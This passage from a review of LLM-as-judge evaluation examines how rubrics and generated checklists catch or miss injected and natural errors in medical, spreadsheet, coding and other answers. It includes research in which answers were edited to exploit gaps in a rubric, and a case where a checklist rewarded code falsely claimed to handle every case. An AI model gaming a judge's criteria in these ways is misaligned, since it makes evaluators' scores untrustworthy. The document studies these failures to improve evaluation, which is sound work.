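Most errors left the score unchanged. HealthBench Professional, which contains tasks from clinicians' work, did little better than chance. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample.

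In some pairs, the faulty copy scored higher. This was partly noise, because the judge graded the two answers separately and its verdicts varied. Repeating the HealthBench grading with the same judge, GPT-4.1, changed the result for 13 percent of pairs but barely affected the overall paired AUROC.

Using a better judge reduced the problem only slightly. On another set of HealthBench pairs, where a different model injected the errors, paired AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties were the most common result for all three.

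#### Which errors had a matching criterion

To measure coverage, three models judged whether each question-specific HealthBench criterion concerned the content changed by an injected error. By majority vote, they found such a match in only 8 percent of the 14,374 combinations of error and criterion, and 66 percent of the answers with injected errors had no criterion covering the error. This table compares coverage with detection. It leaves out failure to seek information, which had only six pairs.

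| Injected error | No covering criterion | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 24% | 0.846 |
| Treatment error | 45% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 47% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 47% | 0.675 |
| Omission | 35% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 41% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 64% | 0.552 |
| Dosage error | 72% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 79% | 0.541 |
| Additional diagnosis | 80% | 0.524 |
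| Threshold error | 88% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 95% | 0.516 |

Errors that the rubric covered better were generally easier to detect. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer will send the patient to hospital, so they will almost automatically include a criterion for under-triage. They will find it much harder to predict that an answer will give a blood pressure target that is off by five points, or invent a study. Every such number or citation would need its own criterion.

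Coverage did not guarantee detection, though. Omissions had the second-best coverage but a paired AUROC of only 0.615. Farrow and colleagues also calculated paired AUROC for single criteria. It averaged 0.609 for criteria that covered the error, which means the verdict counted against the faulty copy only about 22 percentage points more often than against the original.

Some of these criteria may have been of little use because the original had already failed them. The labeling was also loose, since a criterion counted as covering a dosage error if it mentioned the drug. The judge may also have given wrong verdicts. The researchers call coverage the main limiting factor. Lack of coverage explains why two-thirds of the errors had little chance of changing the score, but something else must explain the weak results for the rest.

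### The trade-off between specific and broad criteria

A broad criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers every factual error in principle. HealthBench includes 34 broad criteria that physicians agreed on in advance and applied to many different questions. However, their paired AUROC averaged 0.54, which Farrow and colleagues contrast with 0.61 for question-specific criteria.

But the 0.61 applies only to question-specific criteria that covered the error. More than nine in ten didn't cover it, and those averaged 0.51, which is close to chance. All question-specific criteria together therefore averaged about 0.52, slightly below the generic ones.

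The advantage of a matching criterion also depended on the kind of error. Matching criteria averaged 0.64 for threshold errors and 0.62 for dosage errors, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for generic criteria. The judge rarely detected a wrong number unless a criterion directed it to the relevant drug or threshold. For treatment errors, generic criteria did about as well as matching ones (0.67 and 0.68). GPT-4.1 may be more accurate about which treatments are appropriate than about exact doses and thresholds.

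Results on broad criteria depend more on which judge applies them. When two of the three judges assessed the same answer, they agreed on 88 to 91 percent of question-specific criteria but only 71 to 82 percent of generic ones. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that when judges lost access to the marking key, their scores moved further from those given with the full rubric, and reasoning effort mattered more. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the average gap was 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. The study concludes that without a rubric, a judge has to work out the answer to the question in order to grade a response.

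Longer rubrics do not easily solve this problem either. On HealthBench questions with more criteria, ties were less common, but paired AUROC was no higher overall. Among pairs that did not tie, the original scored higher 88 percent of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68 percent with the longest. Extra criteria unrelated to the error add random variation to the judge's scores, which breaks ties both for and against the original.

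Fixed rubrics also have a mathematical limit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true measure of quality has zero correlation with the rubric's predictions. For example, suppose a rubric with ten criteria is used to score at least twelve answers. Weighting the ten verdicts and adding a constant produces scores in a space of at most 11 dimensions, but the quality of the answers can vary in at least 12. At least one pattern of quality is therefore uncorrelated with the scores from every possible weighting.

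Chen and colleagues treat this as a reason to write new criteria for each task. The theorem proves only that such a pattern exists, not that it resembles anything people care about. A rubric must fail for some conceivable standard, but it can still do well on the errors that matter most. The medical results are more informative, because those errors came from documented failures of medical models.

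### Naming the error types in the rubric

If a rubric misses errors because its criteria don't cover them, one remedy is to add criteria that do. Farrow and colleagues turned the descriptions of their 13 error types into criteria worth −7 points each. GPT-4.1 then applied these criteria to the 500 original HealthBench answers and the 1,921 faulty copies. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reported the injected type of error in the faulty copies and in the matching originals.

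| Error named in the rubric | Faulty copies flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Dosage error | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Threshold error | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The new criterion seems to solve the problem of fabricated evidence almost completely. Judges using the ordinary rubrics had missed nearly all of these errors, and judges using the new criterion raised few false alarms on the originals.

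As a stricter control, the researchers replaced the invented study in 30 faulty answers with a real, hand-checked one published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the 30, often on the grounds that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also flagged 8 of 10 answers with real studies from before 2024. The judge was apparently reacting to citations it didn't recognise, whether or not they were genuine.

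The false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent is therefore misleading, because it comes from answers that may have contained few specific citations. The results for answers that cite real studies indicate that the criterion had little or no ability to separate real from invented research. Shah and colleagues' test of outdated legal citations needed a matched control for the same reason. The medical samples are small, and a real study inserted in place of an invented one might not support the sentence around it, but GPT-4.1's stated reason was often that the study did not exist.

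GPT-4.1 reported a failure to seek information in about 45 percent of the 500 original answers, which had no injected error, so that criterion would penalise them too. It also often mislabelled errors. More than half of the answers with an over-triage, treatment or contraindication error met the criterion for some other type. A mislabelled error can still lower the total score as it should, but the label will mislead a developer who uses it to diagnose a model.

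Even an explicit warning was not enough for the judge to catch dosage and threshold errors. A criterion for penalising wrong doses does not include the right dose, so the judge still has to know it. A criterion that names a type of error covers every error of that type, but it helps the judge less than one that includes the correct fact.

### Checking each claim by search

A search can supply facts that neither the rubric writer nor the judge considered. Farrow and colleagues built a simple version of SAFE, an existing fact-checking system. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, turned each claim into a Google search and decided whether the results supported it. They tested this version on 380 pairs of answers that had tied under the HealthBench rubric, so it was tested on errors the rubric had already missed. They excluded omissions because the system can only check claims that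 an answer makes.

The system extracted the injected error as a claim in 88.7 percent of faulty answers and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5 percent of those cases, so it caught about 78 percent of the errors overall. But the same check also flagged claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers, which did not contain the injected errors. The difference of about 22 percentage points is an improvement on the rubric, which distinguished none of these faulty answers from their originals, but it is much smaller than the detection rate alone suggests.

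| Injected error | Extracted error flagged | Original text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 100% | 54% |
| Dosage error | 94% | 56% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 85% | 40% |
| Overgeneralisation | 78% | 64% |
| Under-triage | 74% | 62% |
| Threshold error | 73% | 53% |

Each row has only 29 to 36 pairs, so the differences between error types are uncertain. Search probably helps most with statements that a web page can directly confirm or contradict, such as a dose or the existence of a study. Searching for a single claim is less likely to settle whether a patient should go to hospital, because that depends on several facts.

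Some objections to the unverified originals may have been correct. Better sources might also reduce the false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough system that checks claims against a medical library. But it split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

### Can a rubric distract a judge from other errors?

In the main medical experiment, missing coverage meant that a judge could recognise an error and still have no way to penalise it. Farrow and colleagues sent each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so when GPT-4.1 decided whether an answer recommended a blood test, its view of the dose could not affect that decision. A rubric might also cause redirected attention, in which a judge concentrates on the listed criteria and overlooks an error it would have caught without them. This can happen when a judge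 reads the whole rubric and then gives an overall grade.

Gaps in a rubric and distraction caused by its length need different remedies. Adding a criterion fills a gap, but if long lists distract judges, it might also make them more likely to miss errors that are still unlisted.

A convincing test of whether a rubric redirects a judge's attention would have the same judge score the same answers on the same scale, with and without the rubric. The answers would include errors that no criterion covers but that the judge catches without the rubric. They would also include harmless edits to measure changes in strictness. No experiment found so far meets all these conditions, so redirected attention remains plausible but unproven.

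In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo missed more errors with a rubric than without one. This is only partial evidence that the rubric caused the misses, because the scale changed too and the judge also reacted to fewer harmless edits. In the MedHallu study, GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher in 88 percent of easy pairs with the generic rubric but only 66 percent with question-level rubrics. It could evidently recognise many errors that had no effect on its scores when it used the question-level rubrics. Gaps in what those rubrics cover are enough to explain this, because the generic rubric includes direct questions about factual accuracy.

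Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that telling a judge what to look for also permits it to ignore everything else. They rely on *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which calls this "criteria loophole bias". In their broadest test, Li and colleagues took 1,056 pairs of answers with known preferences and had GPT-4o-mini edit the weaker answer in each pair to exploit a model-written rubric. Six judges scored the answers with and without that rubric. The table shows how many percentage points the rubric added to each judge's accuracy.

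| Judge | Unedited pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.3 | −0.1 |
| QwQ-32B | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| o4-mini | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The rubric slightly helped five of the six judges on ordinary pairs and slightly hurt all six on edited ones. The losses ranged from one pair to about 23 out of 1,056. The fact that all six judges did worse suggests a real effect, but they saw the same pairs, so these are not six independent results.

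The edits also made the weaker answer more attractive under the rubric, which is different from adding an error that the rubric doesn't cover. A judge could notice all of the answer's original faults and still prefer it because of features that the criteria reward.

Li and colleagues tested loopholes more directly by editing creative writing and role-play answers to target gaps in the rubric. In creative writing, large score increases were 8 to 12 percentage points more common for edited answers than for unedited ones. In role-play, the edits had almost no effect on the three judges without extended reasoning but a clear effect on the two reasoning models. The researchers did not report how the same edits scored without a rubric, so a judge with no criteria might have raised its scores just as much.

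Another of their experiments does show that a long list can overload a judge. The researchers used role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults, each linked to a detailed criterion. When judges considered many dimensions together, they reported no more than about 15 faults, even when there were more. When they considered one dimension at a time, this limit disappeared, but they reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. The rubric covered these faults, so the result concerns how many criteria a judge can handle at once, not errors outside the list.

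A bad rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a result in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, from 55.6 to 42.9 percent. The drop in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the rubrics distracted the judge from errors outside their criteria, because a wrong or irrelevant criterion can also reward the worse answer directly.

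*Rubrics Carry the Standard* offers evidence that a rubric can also focus a judge's attention usefully. Three Claude judges that gave a free-form verdict passed every correct report, but also passed 75 to 100 percent of reports with a missed finding. With six handwritten checks, the judge caught every flaw and still passed about 96 percent of the correct reports. It did equally well when the researchers combined the checks into one paragraph, so considering several criteria at once did not stop it from catching the flaws. But the checks covered these flaws, and testing whether a rubric draws attention away from other errors would require a flaw that none of the six checks mentioned.

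## How generated checklists are made and where they fail

Handwritten criteria work well when they cover the errors that occur, but a developer with thousands of different questions can't write a list for each one. Developers usually have a model write the checklists instead. The errors a generated checklist can catch depend largely on what the model was given when writing it.

### From a question to a checklist

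*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that reproduces ten published methods for generating yes-or-no criteria, sometimes with weights. On a checklist of eight unweighted criteria, changing one verdict moves an answer's score by 12.5 percentage points.

The simplest way to generate a checklist is to give a model only the instruction. TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) does this, and its prompt limits the list to between two and eight items. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from general qualities such as fluency and breaks each one into yes-or-no questions that apply to a whole set of answers. The 2025 version of *CheckEval* reports that average agreement between 12 judge models rose by 0.45. This means the judges were more consistent, but it doesn't show that they detect more errors.

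Other methods, such as RocketEval, also give the model a reference answer. *Check-Eval* (Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo, 2024) works with or without a reference text. Chen and colleagues describe related methods that take criteria from survey articles or court judgments.

In a contrastive method, the developer gives a model several answers of different quality and has it write criteria that separate the better ones from the worse. The answers may come from a dataset where people have already marked which they prefer, or the developer may generate them, often with weaker models.

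In the shirt problem, these methods might produce the following criteria:

| The model sees | A likely criterion | Does the 35.20-dollar answer fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Applies the discount before the tax | No |
| The question, which it solves first | Ends at 33 dollars | Yes |
| A reference with only the total | Ends at 33 dollars | Yes |
| A reference with the working | Subtracts 10 dollars | Yes |
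| Answers with different discounts | Calculates the discount as 10 dollars | Yes |
| Answers that differ only in clarity | Explains each step | No |

A model given only the question could also write the checklist item "calculates the discount correctly". This item covers the error, but the judge still has to work out 25 percent of 40.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the difference, from a question about the derivative of 2x² + 5x. The standard prompt produced a criterion about applying the power rule correctly. A prompt called Specify, which tells the model to consider possible answers, produced one that includes the result, 4x + 5. A Specify checklist is in effect a self-written reference answer split into criteria, and it has the same weakness. If the model miscalculates the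 discount as 8 dollars while writing the list, the correct answer will fail.

The contrastive method depends on which answers the model sees. On an easy question, all the sampled answers may have the right discount, so comparing them won't show that the discount matters. The method also needs some way to tell which answer is better. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discards any criterion that favours answers from Llama 3 8B over those from the stronger GPT-4o. This is reasonable on average but could remove a good criterion when the weaker model is right.

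### Using a checklist only for some answers

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether generated checklists bring judges closer to human judgments, but they did not inject errors into the answers. For pairwise comparison, they used 885 pairs from LLMBar and measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer that people preferred. For direct scoring, they used 250 answers that three experts had rated from 1 to 5.

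The researchers had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways. They used the standard prompt, the Specify prompt and TICK's prompt without its examples, asked for lists half as long and one and a half times as long, and had the model criticise and revise its own list. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried using a checklist only where the judge was inconsistent. Each judge first evaluated an item ten times without a checklist. In pairwise comparison, the judge received the checklist only if the less popular answer got at least a set number of the ten votes. In direct scoring, it received the checklist only if the ten scores varied enough.

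In pairwise comparison, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Using checklists selectively often worked better than never or always using them, and 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method showed statistically significant differences. In direct scoring, none of the 48 combinations did, and the standard checklist gave the lowest agreement with people for four judges. No single way of writing the checklist was best in all cases. GPT-4o did best with Specify in both formats, and its worst pairwise result came from the self-revised lists.

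Using a checklist only when a judge's scores are inconsistent may fail to catch subtle errors in single answers. A judge that misses the wrong discount might give the faulty shirt solution a 9 all ten times. Because the scores don't vary, the judge never receives the checklist that could have helped. If the same judge compares the faulty solution with the sound one, it has little basis for choosing between them, so its votes may split and trigger the checklist. This could partly explain why selective use helped only in pairwise comparison, though the study did not test it.

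The human ratings were also a weak standard for direct scoring. The experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues examined checklists that had lowered one small judge's agreement with people. For about 40 percent of the items, removing that item alone brought the judge closer to the human ratings. Yet when they read a sample of these apparently harmful items, they considered more than 85 percent usable, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. A sound criterion can lower agreement if the raters overlooked what it checks. Researchers cannot distinguish that case from a bad criterion using preference data, but they can by injecting an error.

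### Criteria written by people and by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written checklists with human ones on 1,147 answer pairs chosen to be difficult. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. The table gives a judge's preference accuracy with no checklist, with one it wrote itself, and with the human one.

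| Judge | None | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges did 22 to 28 points better with human criteria than with their own, and the gap was about as large for the stronger judges. Self-written checklists added only two to three points for the last four judges in the table. Even that gain may overstate the value of the checklists, because they also made the judge work through the answers, whereas a judge without a checklist had to give its verdict immediately.

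More criteria helped only when people had written them. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 75.4 percent with two human-written criteria per question to 85.3 percent with eight. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 48.0 percent with four model-written checklists to 46.8 percent with 32.

#### How many criteria were unnecessary

Zhang and colleagues compared criteria generated by five methods with criteria written by humans. The generated lists included 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The researchers call this unmatched share a hallucination rate, but a criterion may be valid even if the human writer left it out.

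A separate rating of how necessary each criterion was better shows how many were useless. Of the 732 model-written criteria, 17.9 percent received the lowest rating, compared with 10.1 percent of the 574 human-written ones. Models also wrote extremely strict criteria more often (12.8 percent against 7.7 percent), and the strictness of their criteria was less closely related to how much the requirement mattered.

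#### Checklists that reversed the verdict

A model-written checklist can lead a judge to prefer the worse answer. In one case, a user asked for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another database system, in "all the cases". The human-written criteria required an answer to acknowledge that this is unrealistic and to define which queries it supports. The model-written checklist required particular software libraries and full coverage. Using this checklist, the judge accepted code falsely described as handling everything and rejected an honest partial solution.

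In the other example, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written checklist gave credit for asking for the rate. The generated one checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3 percent passed and the one that asked for the rate failed.

In both cases, the model that wrote the checklist accepted a faulty premise in the question, so the criteria penalised the answer that pointed out the problem. FBI similarly reports that GPT-4-Turbo preferred answers with unjustified assumptions more often when it was given more guidance.

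The same weakness was more severe on safety questions, where preference accuracy was 25 to 39 percent with model-written checklists and 89 to 95 percent with human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models failing to write criteria for when to refuse a request.

### Why accuracy can fall below that of no checklist

Shen and colleagues reported the fall in GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy that Chen and colleagues cite. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on PPE, a set of about 10,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. Each judge wrote its own criteria.

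| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Shen and colleagues' full method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The drop applies to criteria written from the question alone. Both judges lost 10 to 16 points on both sets. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria add noise or distract the judge.

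Ties could also explain much of the low score. Under the paper's scoring rule, the judge prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every JudgeBench pair, so broad criteria may often give them the same total. Suppose a checklist gets 43 of 100 pairs right, 30 wrong and 27 tied. If ties count as failures, its accuracy is 43 percent. If each tie counts as half, as in paired AUROC, the result is 56.5 percent, about the same as GPT-4o without a checklist. A score below 50 percent therefore doesn't prove that the criteria favoured worse answers. Zhou and Tan avoid this ambiguity by reporting ties separately. In their test of TICK on 100 preference pairs, the preferred answer scored higher in 75, lower in 10 and the same in 15.

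In the full method, the model first writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. In the shirt problem, it might replace "calculates the price correctly" with separate criteria for the discount and the tax. The method then removes criteria that overlap or favour the weaker model, and reduces the weight of those that tend to give the same verdicts.

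The sample answers may have helped partly by supplying correct results. GPT-4o scored 62.3 percent on JudgeBench when all the samples came from GPT-4o, 72.4 percent when they all came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 73.3 percent when they came from both. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of reasoning styles. But JudgeBench covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, and if Gemini solved problems that GPT-4o could not, its answers would have acted like reference answers. The fact-level medical rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested may have helped in the same way.

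### Finding criteria and choosing among them

A checklist can lack an important criterion because the model never wrote it or because a later step dropped it. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) separated these causes in due diligence, the review of documents before a business deal. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each test task. One criterion required the summary to include a total contract value of $43.2 million.

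GPT-5.6 Sol wrote criteria after searching the documents in several ways, including going through contract provisions, following a company or person across documents, and starting from stated facts. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6 percent of the experts' criteria. During development, each new kind of search raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points.

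The researchers then ranked the candidates without using the experts' list. They ranked each candidate by its average similarity to the five most similar candidates, so ideas that the model had repeated came first. For comparison, they also selected candidates using the experts' list, each time taking the one that added the most coverage.

| Criteria kept | Ranked by similarity | Chosen using the experts' list |
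|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Sixty well-chosen criteria could cover everything that the whole pool covered, but the 60 chosen by the ranking covered less than half of it. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that choosing criteria is now a substantial bottleneck. Their ranking may exaggerate the problem, though, because it favours repetition, while good coverage needs criteria that differ from one another. The 53-point gap at 60 criteria is between this ranking and a selection made with knowledge of the answer, which no real system could match.

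In another of their results, a rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single call covered about 80 percent of the experts' criteria, more than the top 200 from the ranked pool, which makes selection look less important. The single rubric may have been long, so this isn't a comparison at equal length, but a developer would want to try a single call before building a large pool.

The coverage figures are also much higher than the 26 to 54 percent in RubricBench. The due diligence model was newer, could read the source documents and wrote hundreds of candidate criteria, whereas the RubricBench lists averaged 4 to 15. The model that wrote the due diligence criteria also decided whether they matched the experts' criteria, and nobody checked its decisions.

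### Testing a checklist with known errors

*Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies mutation testing, which plants known faults, to generated rubrics. A model first compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,000 tasks and turned the recurring defects into 201 reusable instructions for damaging an answer. For a new question, one model writes a rubric and another writes a good answer. Mubric then makes several faulty copies of that answer, and a model confirms that each defect is present and makes the answer worse.

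The judge scores the original and each copy with the rubric. A defect counts as caught if the total score falls by at least 8 points out of 100, or if the score on any item falls by at least 2 points out of 4. Mubric revises the rubric to address the missed defects, and keeps the revision only if the new rubric penalises those defects more than the old one did.

In one worked example for Mubric, the question is how many words people speak on Earth each day. The original answer multiplies 130 words a minute by 60 minutes to get 7,800 words per speaker. The faulty copy changes this to 78,000 but keeps the final estimate of 47 trillion, which no longer follows. The first rubric required arithmetic with "no major calculation errors", yet the judge gave the faulty copy 100 out of 100. After Mubric reworded that item to cover each intermediate calculation, the judge gave the copy 0 out of 4 on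 the item, and the total fell to 82.35.

In another example, a tahini recipe falsely claimed that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. The original seven criteria covered things like ingredients and steps, but none covered this kind of error, so the faulty copy again scored 100. Adding a criterion against false claims about tahini helped lower its score to 87.5. In the arithmetic example, the rubric already had a relevant criterion, but the judge applied it too loosely.

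These are selected examples, and the paper gives no overall detection rate. Mubric also does not include harmless edits as a control, so a revision that penalises any departure from the original wording could look like an improvement.

In the main test, on 703 other tasks, Mubric reached a preference accuracy of 57.3 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for the best of six earlier methods and 33.8 percent for TICK. A separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives a better idea of what the planted defects contributed. Accuracy was 47.9 percent with the first rubric and 51.8 percent after Mubric's revisions. When the model revised the rubric without seeing any missed defects, accuracy fell to 45.4 percent.

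#### False passes and false fails

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on real errors instead of injected ones. Three recent models each completed 259 spreadsheet tasks, and the benchmark's program compared the resulting cells with a reference workbook. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80 percent of the target cells matched. A false pass is a wrong output that the judge scores at least 3.5 out of 4, and a false fail is an output that the program accepts but the judge scores below 3.

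The judge passed 29.5 percent of the 312 wrong outputs and failed none of the 190 accepted ones when it used RubricCraft's rubrics. It passed 42.6 percent of the wrong outputs and failed 2.6 percent of the accepted ones when it used rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the input workbook. So RubricCraft did not reduce false passes merely by making the judge harsher. The two rates can't be combined into net discrimination, because a score between 3 and 3.5 counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

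RubricCraft compares attempted solutions to find requirements that the rubric lacks. Suppose the task is to add a column of totals. One attempt uses formulas, while another pastes in fixed numbers that won't update when the data changes. If both get the same score, the rubric is missing a criterion that distinguishes them.

This comparison was probably not the main reason for the lower error rates, however. The model that wrote RubricCraft's rubrics could also see how the reference workbook differed from the input, which the simpler method did not allow. These rubrics performed about as well before any repairs as they did in their final form. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a reference helps than that comparing attempts does.

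The simpler rubrics were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the required fixes, 57 percent against 46 percent, so coverage does not explain the result either. But 14.0 percent of their criteria contradicted values that the benchmark expected, compared with 2.6 percent for RubricCraft. A criterion that covers the right cell but contains the wrong value can make the judge pass an error.

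When RubricCraft used attempts from all three models, it repaired rubrics that had seemed adequate with only one attempt. AI agents reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found mistakes in the reference workbook on 11 of the 19 tasks, so some apparent false passes were probably correct answers. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The same could happen in the shirt problem if every attempt calculated the discount as 8 dollars, because the correct criterion would then look wrong.

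## Whether judges apply listed criteria correctly

A criterion that covers an error helps only if the judge applies it correctly. In Mubric's arithmetic example, the judge accepted a calculation error even though a listed criterion prohibited such errors.

### Accuracy on single criteria

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges make this kind of mistake. Each of their 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion. All the criteria came from earlier benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Nine open-weight models wrote the answers, so the errors in them arose naturally.

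Models also supplied the labels. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, went through each full list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then reconsidered the remaining criteria one at a time. The 2,034 criteria on which they now agreed became the Easy items. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' explanations, and the 1,452 criteria on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed became the Hard items. When people labelled a sample of 160 items, they agreed with 85 percent of the models' labels, so even a perfect judge might score only about 85 percent.

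GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4 percent on the Easy items and 56.0 percent on the Hard ones. On the Hard items, GPT-5.1 reached 72.3 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0 percent. The highest score was 84.8 percent, by o3, which had helped to set the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 percent, partly because the Hard items were chosen to be ones on which it and three other models disagreed. All these scores probably understate accuracy in ordinary use, since the benchmark leaves out the criteria that everyone found easy.

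The next table gives plain accuracy by type of criterion, over both sets of items.

| What the criterion concerns | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of elements | 61.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Completing a stated task | 66.3% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 86.6% |
| Format or structure | 66.8% | 84.9% | 75.9% | 86.1% |
| Counts and lengths | 68.7% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 86.6% |
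| Keeping to a role | 72.0% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Required content | 72.3% | 80.6% | 77.1% | 86.8% |
| Tone | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| All types | 71.2% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 86.2% |

Ordering was GPT-4o's worst category, which fits the FBI result that GPT-4-Turbo with a rubric caught none of the answers that ignored a requested order. But it was the best category for o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, so only some judges have this weakness. A judge can work through a requirement such as "sort the list by publication date" step by step and reach a definite answer. Criteria about keeping to a role were harder for most of the judges, probably because people would also disagree about them.

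Results are similar in exam grading, where the labels come from human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each item of a marking scheme. It agreed with the graders on 78.0 percent of 819 decisions, and on 80.7 percent after seeing five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors.

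### Long reports and coding sessions

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RuVerBench, which tests newer judges on much longer material. It has 2,458 items, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on sessions in which an AI agent worked on a software project. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding sessions 49,400. Before labelling, the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so the remaining criteria are clearer and simpler than those in many rubrics in use. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4 percent, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

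| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

These are balanced accuracies, averaged over four types of criterion. The best judges came close to the human annotators, whose scores benefited because their own labels went into the final labels. On reports, the judges were less accurate on criteria about facts and reasoning than on those about format. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 percent on format and 86.4 percent on logic.

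Peng and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and found two common kinds. A judge may accept partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or add a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain.

One criterion required a table row about a study to include the study's title, a statistical test called the F-test, and industry diversification. The row instead gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, but Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met because the row was informative.

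One criterion for a coding session required everything shown to the user to be in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, but the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked the criterion as met because the user had also written in English. The judge had replaced the criterion with the usually sensible rule of replying in the user's language.

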